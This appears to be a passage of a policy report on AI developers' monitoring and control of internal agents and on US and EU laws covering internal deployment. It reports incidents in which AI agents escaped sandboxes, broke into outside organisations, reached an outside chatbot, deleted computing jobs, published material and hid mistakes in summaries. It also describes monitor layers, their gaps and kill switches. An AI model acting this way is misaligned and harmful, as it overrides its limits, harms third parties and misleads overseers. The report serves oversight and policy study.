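| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Test in an outside environment | Varied; one model was internal |
| Mythos 5 acts without permission online | Reported 4 August | Test by the UK AI Security Institute | Available to some partners |
| Early Mythos Preview versions stop colleagues' evaluations and publish material | February–April | Practical work | Widespread among staff |

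The break-ins at other organisations all happened in training or tests. A review held only once staff relied on the models for much of their work would have come too late to prevent them. A review before first practical use would also have missed the message board, which began in training. In the Hugging Face case, a few researchers were already using the main model, but a review of their work might not have covered ExploitGym. These cases support checking the sandbox, the tasks and the monitoring before a capable model starts a training run or test that gives it tools.

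Depth of use is still relevant if a firm measures it by access instead of share of work. ExploitGym did none of OpenAI's practical work, but its depth measured by access was considerable from the first day because it put tens of thousands of agents on shared infrastructure.

The pattern doesn't show that tests are generally more dangerous than practical work. In hacking tests, developers tell models to attack something, often with safeguards removed, and they run these tests many thousands of times. Anthropic points out that the tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Ordinary office tasks give a model fewer reasons to break into another company.

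### Why the cases do not give rates

Let *N* be the number of sessions at one stage, *r* the chance that a session causes a serious incident, and *q* the share of incidents that a developer both finds and publishes. Then

number of known incidents ≈ *N* × *r* × *q*.

Only the left-hand side is public. Suppose four serious cases are known from tests and one from practical work, and *q* is the same for both. If both had the same number of sessions, tests would be four times as risky per session. If there were ten times as many test sessions as practical ones, practical work would be two and a half times as risky per session.

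The number of sessions is large and mostly unpublished. Information Age reports that OpenAI's retrospective review alone covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The share of incidents that become public is also uncertain, and probably varies with how hard a developer looks for them. OpenAI found the Medicare case and Anthropic found its three breaches only after the Hugging Face incident led them to search old records. A company with no known incidents may have safer models, or it may not have searched its records.

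Disclosure is also selective and sometimes late. Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can propose a case for publication, but technical staff decide which to publish, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI warns that its six cases do not indicate how often misalignment occurs. One of them dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months late. In September, OpenAI was still notifying parties less significantly affected by its models, according to SiliconANGLE.

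OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during GPT-5.6 Sol's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's rate was about one-eighth of the older one's, if the monitor recognised such instructions equally well in both models' summaries.

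## Limiting and monitoring agents once they are in use

After a firm approves an agent for use, it can still limit the harm from whatever the review missed. It can widen the agent's access in stages, log what the agent does, check the logs automatically, pass suspicious cases to people, and stop the work. A failure at any of these steps can make the others useless. For example, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI in June to the trouble that led to the Hugging Face breach, but that the test continued.

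### Access in steps

A new agent doesn't need all the permissions it may eventually have. A firm could widen them in this order:

| Step | What the agent may do | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Read selected files and answer questions | Decide what to do with the answers |
| Propose | Draft changes to code or records | Approve each change |
| Work on a copy | Run code and change files in a test environment | Review the result before using it |
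| Make reversible changes | Change live systems where the firm can undo the change | Check samples and respond to alerts |
| Take irreversible actions | Pay money, delete records, publish material | Approve each action |

The last row keeps human approval however well the agent has performed, because a firm can't make published material secret again.

Estimating how often an agent takes unwanted actions also helps a firm decide when the agent may move up a step. After 3,000 sessions without an unwanted action, for example, the rate at that step is probably below 1 in 1,000. The rate may be different at the next step, because the agent can do things it couldn't do before. An agent that could only draft invoices, for instance, could not have paid the wrong supplier. The first sessions after each change therefore need the closest attention.

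OpenAI restored access in a similar way after the July breach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then provided a more limited way to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that remain active when nobody needs them. Anthropic also cut back the accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

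Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents either in a sandbox or with a classifier that can block an action. People review most of the important code for model development and infrastructure, but only some research code, before it enters the company's shared codebases. A Claude model also compares the stated purpose of each change to these codebases with its actual effects.

### What companies monitored before the breach

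In 2025, the AI safety writer Steven Adler argued in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that developers largely failed to monitor their own use of AI, even though their models wrote security-critical code and analysed safety test results. Like METR, he compared AI development to work with dangerous pathogens.

At a minimum, Adler wanted companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming, and follow up on worrying patterns. He thought more capable models would soon require controls that could intervene in real time. His evidence came from public materials, so he couldn't tell whether companies that didn't mention monitoring were doing it. He therefore advised readers to assume that a company lacked full visibility unless it specifically said otherwise.

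According to IT Brief Australia, by March 2026 OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. In the online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter objected that matching employee reports is a low bar, because employees report only what they happen to notice. Someone replying for OpenAI said that current models' reasoning seems easy to monitor, so a monitor should detect a model that plans to avoid it.

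The Spanish-language news site Diario TI reports that the Hugging Face breach began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running. Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By summer 2026, Adler's description no longer fitted these two companies' everyday coding work but still partly fitted their tests, where the most serious known incidents occurred. His advice still seems reasonable for developers that publish nothing about their monitoring.

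### OpenAI's layers of checking

In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking skills, it added all of Astra's work with tools. On 29 October, the company reported that it also monitored all internal use of Codex and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By November, it was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools.

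The October account describes four layers, which use little computing power at first and more for the cases that remain:

| Layer | How it works | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: activation probes | Small classifiers examine patterns in the model's internal activity | Catching as many possible problems as they can, at the price of false alarms |
| 1: reviewer model | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Finding deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test |
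| 2: investigating agent | An agent reads the whole history and can run code in isolation | Reconstructing what happened |
| 3: automated investigation | Software compares the transcript with network logs and other records | Deciding, for sensitive work, whether to alert a person |

At layer 2, OpenAI uses separate investigators for incidents that may need intervention and for behaviour that researchers should study.

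The probes may miss unfamiliar forms of misalignment, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. The company can use this sample to estimate how much the probes miss. If the reviewer finds two real cases in the 5%, there are probably about 40 in all the unflagged activity, including about 38 that nobody has examined.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends internal Codex use and frontier reinforcement learning straight to the reviewer, without using the probes first. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Because an agent can do a lot within one turn, OpenAI is moving to checks at most 30 minutes apart.

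OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, though the figure varies by type of work. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day in mid-August, so monitoring them at that rate would add more than $120 a day. Sam Altman said in an interview quoted by thezvi that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

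### From an alert to a halt

OpenAI set two 30-minute targets in August. The monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing by default is an important change from the response in June.

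On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping research work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's program requests an identification number. Each time the program needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that number. After a person or monitoring system ends the job, the software starts refusing its requests within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

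OpenAI put the control there because researchers constantly change their own programs, which makes them a poor place for a critical safeguard. After a job is stopped, its program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about the risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, describes full safety cases as a goal the company is still working towards, so the approved documents may fall short of what the term means in aviation or nuclear power.

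CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or system has decided to stop the job. If checks are 30 minutes apart, and the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for a little over an hour and a half. The halt itself would take up less than 1% of that time. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how often a false alert has stopped a job.

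The September case in which an agent reached an outside chatbot shows that responding to a problem can take much longer than detecting it. OpenAI's monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today. But the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports. Control Room should make the shutdown itself faster, but staff could again be unsure what to do. The pause that followed lasted 11 days, according to IT之家, so OpenAI lost far more research time than it would have with a prompt halt.

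Even an hour's delay is too long for some harms, because an agent can delete a database in seconds. For its riskier evaluations, Anthropic therefore built a classifier that acts before the model's command runs. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The replay of the Hugging Face breach

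OpenAI tested its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original incident. If staff had taken another 30 minutes to decide, they would still have had more than 29 hours to stop the attack.

The replay is good evidence that OpenAI has closed the gap this incident exposed. It is weaker evidence that the system would detect other kinds of incidents, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it extended the system.

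The recording also tests only the alarm, not whether people would now respond to it better than they did in June. Monitoring depends on how much a model's reasoning and actions reveal its intentions, which can vary between models. Diario TI notes that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

One success would reveal little about the detection rate even if OpenAI had picked the case at random. Monitors that detect only 5% of escapes would detect a single escape 5% of the time, so one success rules out only rates below 5% at 95% confidence. Counting the September case as a second success raises that limit to about 22%, because monitors with a 22% detection rate would detect two independent escapes in a row about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

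The September case is better evidence than the replay because it was a real escape that OpenAI had not seen before. But even the 22% figure rests on the assumption that the known cases are typical, and people are more likely to learn of an escape if the monitors detected it.

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI also used simulated incidents, including some in which advanced agents tried to avoid or disable the monitors. Simulations can cover far more situations than one recording, but they leave out kinds of failure nobody thought to simulate.

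### Anthropic's coverage and gaps

Anthropic's main monitoring system checks internal work after it happens. In April, one monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, read the reasoning and output of agents for most internal users. It covered all such output from the most common agent tools and samples from elsewhere. A second monitor also read the prompts, for a quarter of the exchanges in which those common tools took an action. Most sessions contain many actions, so this monitor is more likely to read part of a session than any given action. If the sampling is independent, it has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of reading at least one of ten actions.

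Anthropic also published measurements of how well the monitors work. After it let the second monitor reason in writing before reaching a verdict, the monitor flagged 100% of artificial dangerous transcripts, up from 92%, and 1% of ordinary internal traffic, up from 0.3%. Of seven real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour, the new version flagged five and the old version flagged six, but seven cases are too few to show which is better.

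Anthropic acknowledges several gaps in its monitoring. In April, the system did not cover reinforcement learning, which has its own monitors, most evaluations, or some uses of agents. The system flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview deleted many computing jobs by mistake, but a later filter did not pass them on to human reviewers, probably because it targets more serious risks. Anthropic regularly changes that filter without measuring whether the changes make it miss more incidents. It also had not tested how well its staff investigate alerts. By the end of August, it had extended the monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

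A METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system and found weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups have not verified OpenAI's fixes.

METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring again during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that outsiders continuously assess internal monitoring and agents' permissions and report at least quarterly. Continuous assessment suits a system whose filters change regularly, since a single assessment could soon be out of date.

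### How many people the alerts require

However many automated layers a firm uses, people must judge the cases that remain. Let *N* be the number of sessions a day, *f* the share that raises a false alarm, and *t* the hours a person needs for each alert. Then

daily review time = *N* × *f* × *t*.

If 0.1% of one million daily sessions trigger false alarms, people receive 1,000 false alerts a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts.

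| Sessions a day | False-alarm rate | Minutes per alert | False alerts a day | Eight-hour shifts a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 100 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 1,000 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 1,000 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 15 | 10,000 | 313 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 100 | 3 |

The first three rows could describe one firm where every employee used the agent from the start. Adoption stays at 100% while the work of reviewing alerts grows a hundredfold. Deeper use can also make each alert slower to judge, because a reviewer needs more time to reconstruct a day-long session than a ten-minute one.

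Published rates fall on both sides of the 0.1% in the example. OpenAI had 1,000 alerts from "tens of millions" of sessions over five months, which is about seven alerts a day and a rate of at most 0.01%. Anthropic's monitors flag about 1% of the traffic they check, before any filtering. The two companies count different units, so the figures don't show whose monitor is more precise.

Filtering saves a lot of labour. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. If people spent 15 minutes on each, they would need 25,000 hours, or 625 people working 40 hours each. At the same rate, the 50 or so cases that people see would take about 12.5 hours. But nobody looks at what the filter wrongly discards, as the mistaken deletions show.

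Reviewers can also lose confidence in the alerts. If ten of a million daily sessions are dangerous, and the monitor catches nine of them but also raises 1,000 false alarms, only one alert in 112 is real. A reviewer who handles 32 alerts in a shift would see a real one every three or four shifts, and might come to expect each alert to be false. Anthropic had a similar problem with alerts about its training tasks. Flagged problems began to accumulate faster than the company could fix them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed flawed tasks as false alarms. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

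### Why reliable agents get less human checking

The people who use an agent can catch many mistakes that never trigger an alert, and Anthropic relies on them to do so. Its staff know Mythos Preview's common faults, such as insecure code and exaggerated research results, so they have a reason to review its work. But they also stepped in less often because the model was reliable. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire him for harder climbs.

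A simple calculation shows how a better agent can cause more unnoticed harm:

unnoticed failures = tasks × failure rate × share of tasks that nobody checks.

Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a day and fails at 1% of them, and people leave 10% of its work unchecked. About one failure a day goes unnoticed. Its successor fails at 0.2% of tasks, so the firm gives it 5,000 a day and leaves 80% unchecked. About eight failures a day now go unnoticed, even though the new agent's failure rate is a fifth of the old one's.

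Each reduction in checking can seem sensible, since someone who has just read 500 correct changes expects the next one to be correct too. A firm could keep checking a random sample, but a sample of 100 of the 5,000 tasks each day would contain a failure only about once every five days. Over several months, that would help the firm estimate the failure rate, but it would prevent very few failures. Human checking prevents more harm if the firm reserves it for tasks where a failure would be serious or irreversible, and keeps checking those tasks even after a long run of good results.

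## Legal duties and reports on developers' internal use

Most of what outsiders know about internal reviews and monitoring comes from developers that chose to publish it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report some of this information to officials. The state laws apply only to companies that train the most capable models, and New York and Illinois modeled theirs on California's.

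### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The act applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Such a developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

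All frontier developers must report serious incidents, but only large ones, as measured by revenue, must plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. A company that trained a very capable model purely for its own use might have little revenue, and it would then be exempt from the internal-use duties unless an affiliate had enough revenue.

Under the act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so giving it to staff does not count. Nor does giving it to outside contractors, if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but not for a model that only staff use.

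*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, contains three other relevant provisions that cover internal use.

First, a large developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also address the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, connects this last requirement with growing concern that advanced systems will evade their controls.

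SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own approach to review before extensive internal use and to follow it, but does not prescribe a particular review. If a developer's framework promised a one-day check, a one-day check would satisfy that part of the framework, however much the testers missed.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. This duty applies whether or not the use is extensive. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

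The third duty applies to developers of any size. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, lists "discover" among the terms the act leaves undefined.

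California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a large developer, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

### What "extensively" could mean

SB 53 doesn't define "extensively" either. Kwon and Casper point out that the threshold could depend on how long or how much a company uses a model, how far it has integrated the model into its systems, or how much it relies on the output. Which actual cases meet the threshold depends on the reading.

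| Case | By number of staff | By volume of use | By reliance on the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview after its 24-hour review | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive, at least by April |
| OpenAI's research model during the Hugging Face breach | Not extensive, since only a few staff used it | Probably extensive, since OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents | Not extensive, since the agents were taking a test |
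| An engineer's agent that runs ten minutes a day and could delete a database | Not extensive | Not extensive | Probably not extensive |

It is also unclear whether running a model in a test counts as "use". If it doesn't, the clause would not have applied to the ExploitGym runs under any of the three readings. None of them covers the engineer's agent, because its danger comes from what it can access.

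California's procedure for updating the act's definitions doesn't cover this word. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

There is a case for leaving the word undefined. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The growth in agent use at OpenAI during 2026 supports the point about speed, since any limit set in law in January would have been out of date within months.

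But leaving "extensive" undefined lets each developer decide when its own duty begins, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to decide late. The state could keep the flexibility and weaken the duty less by requiring every framework to state how the company measures its internal use and at what level it considers that use extensive. The attorney general could then hold the company to that level, and outsiders could compare companies' thresholds.

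### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed considerably after the governor first signed it on 19 December 2025. She signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with one that closely follows SB 53. It has the same thresholds for computing and revenue, the same definition of "deploy", and the same undefined "extensively". Large developers must send summaries of internal-use risk every three months here too. But several differences could matter in practice:

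- A developer that wants another reporting schedule needs the state's agreement. In California it only has to specify a reasonable one.
- It must report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion.
- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it renews at least every two years. Operating without one can cost $1,000 a day.
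- The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

Fines under RAISE reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and Pozza and colleagues note that it can make rules. The office could use this power to define "extensively", and the bill also lets it consider additional reporting requirements. Unlike California's act, RAISE does not protect whistleblowers, according to Kwon and Casper.

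Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* repeats the phrase "use it extensively internally". According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the act has the same three-monthly summaries of internal-use risk, the same 72-hour limit as New York's law and the same fines. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't need a framework until 1 January 2028. Lawyers disagree about when incident reports and whistleblower protections start. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* puts them in 2028 as well, while Morrison Foerster gives no later date for them.

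Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits of large developers by independent outside auditors, starting in 2028. The auditors will check whether a developer has complied with its framework, including whatever it wrote about extensive internal use. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

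These audits could expose a company that ignores its own rules, but they are less useful against one that wrote weak rules and follows them.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service. Its definition of "putting into service" includes supply "for own use", and Kwon and Casper conclude that deploying a system internally in the EU triggers the Act's obligations.

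Two research exemptions could narrow these duties. The first covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Kwon and Casper argue that it ends once a company puts the system to work, whether inside or outside the company. The second covers systems that a company builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. They would apply it to a model built to study how deception arises, but not to an agent that speeds up work on the next commercial model. The same agent could do both kinds of work, and the boundaries of the exemptions remain untested.

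The Act's further rules for general-purpose models, as distinct from the systems built on them, took effect on 2 August 2025. They apply when a provider places a model on the market. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, also treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, so the rules may cover unreleased models. Kwon and Casper think most models in practical internal use would qualify, because internal agents need tools and connections to other software.

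A *Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025, describes how providers that sign it can comply with the Act. It requires signatories to assess risks throughout the life of any model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most dangerous general-purpose models. They must evaluate a model again when it crosses certain thresholds in the computing used to train it, the computing used to run it, or what it has the means to do. Under the code, a change such as access to additional tools can require an updated report.

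This comes closer to addressing depth of use than anything in the state laws, because giving an agent more permissions can trigger a new assessment even without new training. The provider still decides whether a change is large enough, and it has to act only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the change materially undermines its earlier safety justification.

Charnock and colleagues note that the code's Model Report must describe how the provider has used the model and expects to use it, including to build, oversee and evaluate other models. But Kwon and Casper write that providers must submit these reports only for models on the market, and that regulators mainly receive a high-level framework for purely internal ones. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, under which internal use can count as placing a model on the market. Developers would presumably favour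 the reading that requires fewer documents.

| Law | In force | What starts the internal-use duties | What officials receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A decision to use a model "extensively"; for summaries, every three months | Risk summaries, and critical incidents within 15 days, at the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same | Risk summaries, and critical incidents within 72 hours, at an office of the Department of Financial Services |
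| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same | Risk summaries at the state's emergency management and homeland security agency; incidents within 72 hours there and at the attorney general's office; redacted audit reports at both |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | Putting a system into service for own use; afterwards, a material change | A safety framework, reports of serious incidents, and Model Reports for models on the market |

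### Would the incidents of 2026 have counted?

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same narrow way. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare injured nobody, and nothing published suggests they caused damage close to $1 billion.

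The remaining category, deception, covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception might not apply. But OpenAI could have argued that the agents evaded its controls by breaking out of a sandbox, without deceiving anyone. The Medicare case would be even harder to fit into this category, because the agent attacked a third party's website.

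OpenAI has since asked California to change the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Both break-ins match that description and happened at stages that "extensive internal use" may not cover.

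If the Medicare case had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it well before it emailed Australia in September. Counting from 12 August, by which time OpenAI's security team had documented the case, the report would have been due by 27 August under California's limit and by 15 August under New York's. But the state laws require developers to send these reports to state offices, not to tell the organisation that a model broke into, so Services Australia could still have had to wait for OpenAI's email after a California office had received the full report.

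### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the laws as of January 2026, together with a federal bill, and found three weaknesses in how they handle internal deployment.

One problem is unclear scope, and "extensively" is the clearest example. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced on 29 September 2025, has a different scope problem. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request, but it would ban deploying a non-compliant system only when the system leaves the developer's custody. A company could use such a system internally for years without breaking the ban.

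The gap in the state laws is smaller than the vague wording suggests, because a developer must send the quarterly summaries whether or not it considers its use extensive. But the summaries cover "any assessment" of the risk, so their value depends on how much the developer assessed.

The laws also rely on assessments at fixed points, while internal systems change all the time. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that is assessed in January, then trained further, connected to tools and added to new workflows every day in February. By March it may be very different, but the company owes no new disclosure if it considers each change minor.

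Small changes can add up. Suppose a company reassesses a model only when a single update raises its score on some test by at least 5%. Ten updates of 3% each would never trigger a review, but together they would raise the score by about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). If the company instead compared each version with the last one it had assessed, the second update would trigger a review, because the first two updates together raise the score by about 6%.

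The last weakness is that regulators lack information. When a company sells a model, users, researchers and competitors learn something about it. Purely internal use gives outsiders no such information, so officials may not know there is anything to ask about. The federal bill would let them demand almost everything, but only from developers they already know to be covered. New York's disclosure statements partly solve this by identifying the developers, though not the models they run. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

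This gap seems the most serious, because it limits what officials can do about the other two. A regulator who reads only a summary can't easily tell a careful assessment from a careless one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a similar criticism in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

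Later reports are more favourable to the state laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future rules. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. That is a fair account of the aim, but the law still provides for little verification. Its provisions on internal use give the Office of Emergency Services summaries but no right to test a model or inspect the underlying data.

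Singer and colleagues largely concede this. They write that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Some contributors have since taken related jobs, one at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

AEI's report is mainly relevant to timing. If detailed rules can't keep up with AI, a framework that the company updates itself may stay current longer than a statute. But a summary every three months can also become outdated, and the framework's flexibility doesn't help a regulator verify the summary's contents.

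### What California may change

On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published a four-expert panel's recommendations, which address parts of all three gaps. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel wants independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. Under such a rule, the point at which internal use becomes "extensive" would matter much less.

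Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists further proposals. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design AI. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

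Disclosing computing power would give officials a regular measure of how heavily developers use AI internally, which none of the state laws now requires. Officials could see a sudden increase in the use of agents, but not what those agents have access to.

The panel also suggests that officials, not developers, might assign evaluations to auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers so that developers keep working with them. Illinois bans financial ties between the two, but its auditors could face the same pressure because developers hire them. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and until they pass one, the duties in SB 53 remain unchanged.

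### What a useful report contains

The laws specify little about what a report on internal use should contain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes one standard that would suit California, New York and the EU. The standard is mainly for developers' own safety teams.

Maheshwari and colleagues' scheme has two threats and three risk factors. Harm requires at least one threat and all three factors, so a developer can argue that a model is safe to use by showing that one factor is absent. For example, an agent inclined to sabotage a training run and skilled enough to do it still can't without access to the run. The report should give indicators for each of the six combinations of threat and factor. One of the two threats comes from insiders, and Maheshwari and colleagues would mostly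 keep the indicators for the insider threat confidential, for regulators only.

Under one proposal, a developer would write a new report whenever it puts a substantially more capable or riskier model to internal use, and would include an argument for why the model is safe to deploy. To limit the work, the report could generally focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. But it could then miss a weaker model with wider permissions, unless the developer considers access when deciding which model is riskiest.

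Charnock and colleagues offer a list of questions in four categories, which a safety team could answer one by one.

| Category | Questions the report should answer |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How are internal models related to public ones, and where are they much stronger? How do they score on tests of AI research skills? What share of the computing for running models internally goes to them? |
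| Usage | What tasks do they do? Do they run for seconds, hours or days without human steering? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? |
| Safety measures | What monitoring and controls are in place? Has the developer tried to make a model fool them? How does the model score on tests of misalignment? |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden? Who has access? Which behaviours does the developer watch for, and how will it respond? How does it review and update its practices? |

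The question about human review of the training pipeline is among the most valuable, because developers have published so little about what people check.

The two schemes work well together. A developer can gather the facts using the four categories, then use the threats and factors to build an argument about risk from them. A developer that only answered the questions could write a long, accurate report without ever saying whether the model was safe to use.

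### Trade secrets and security

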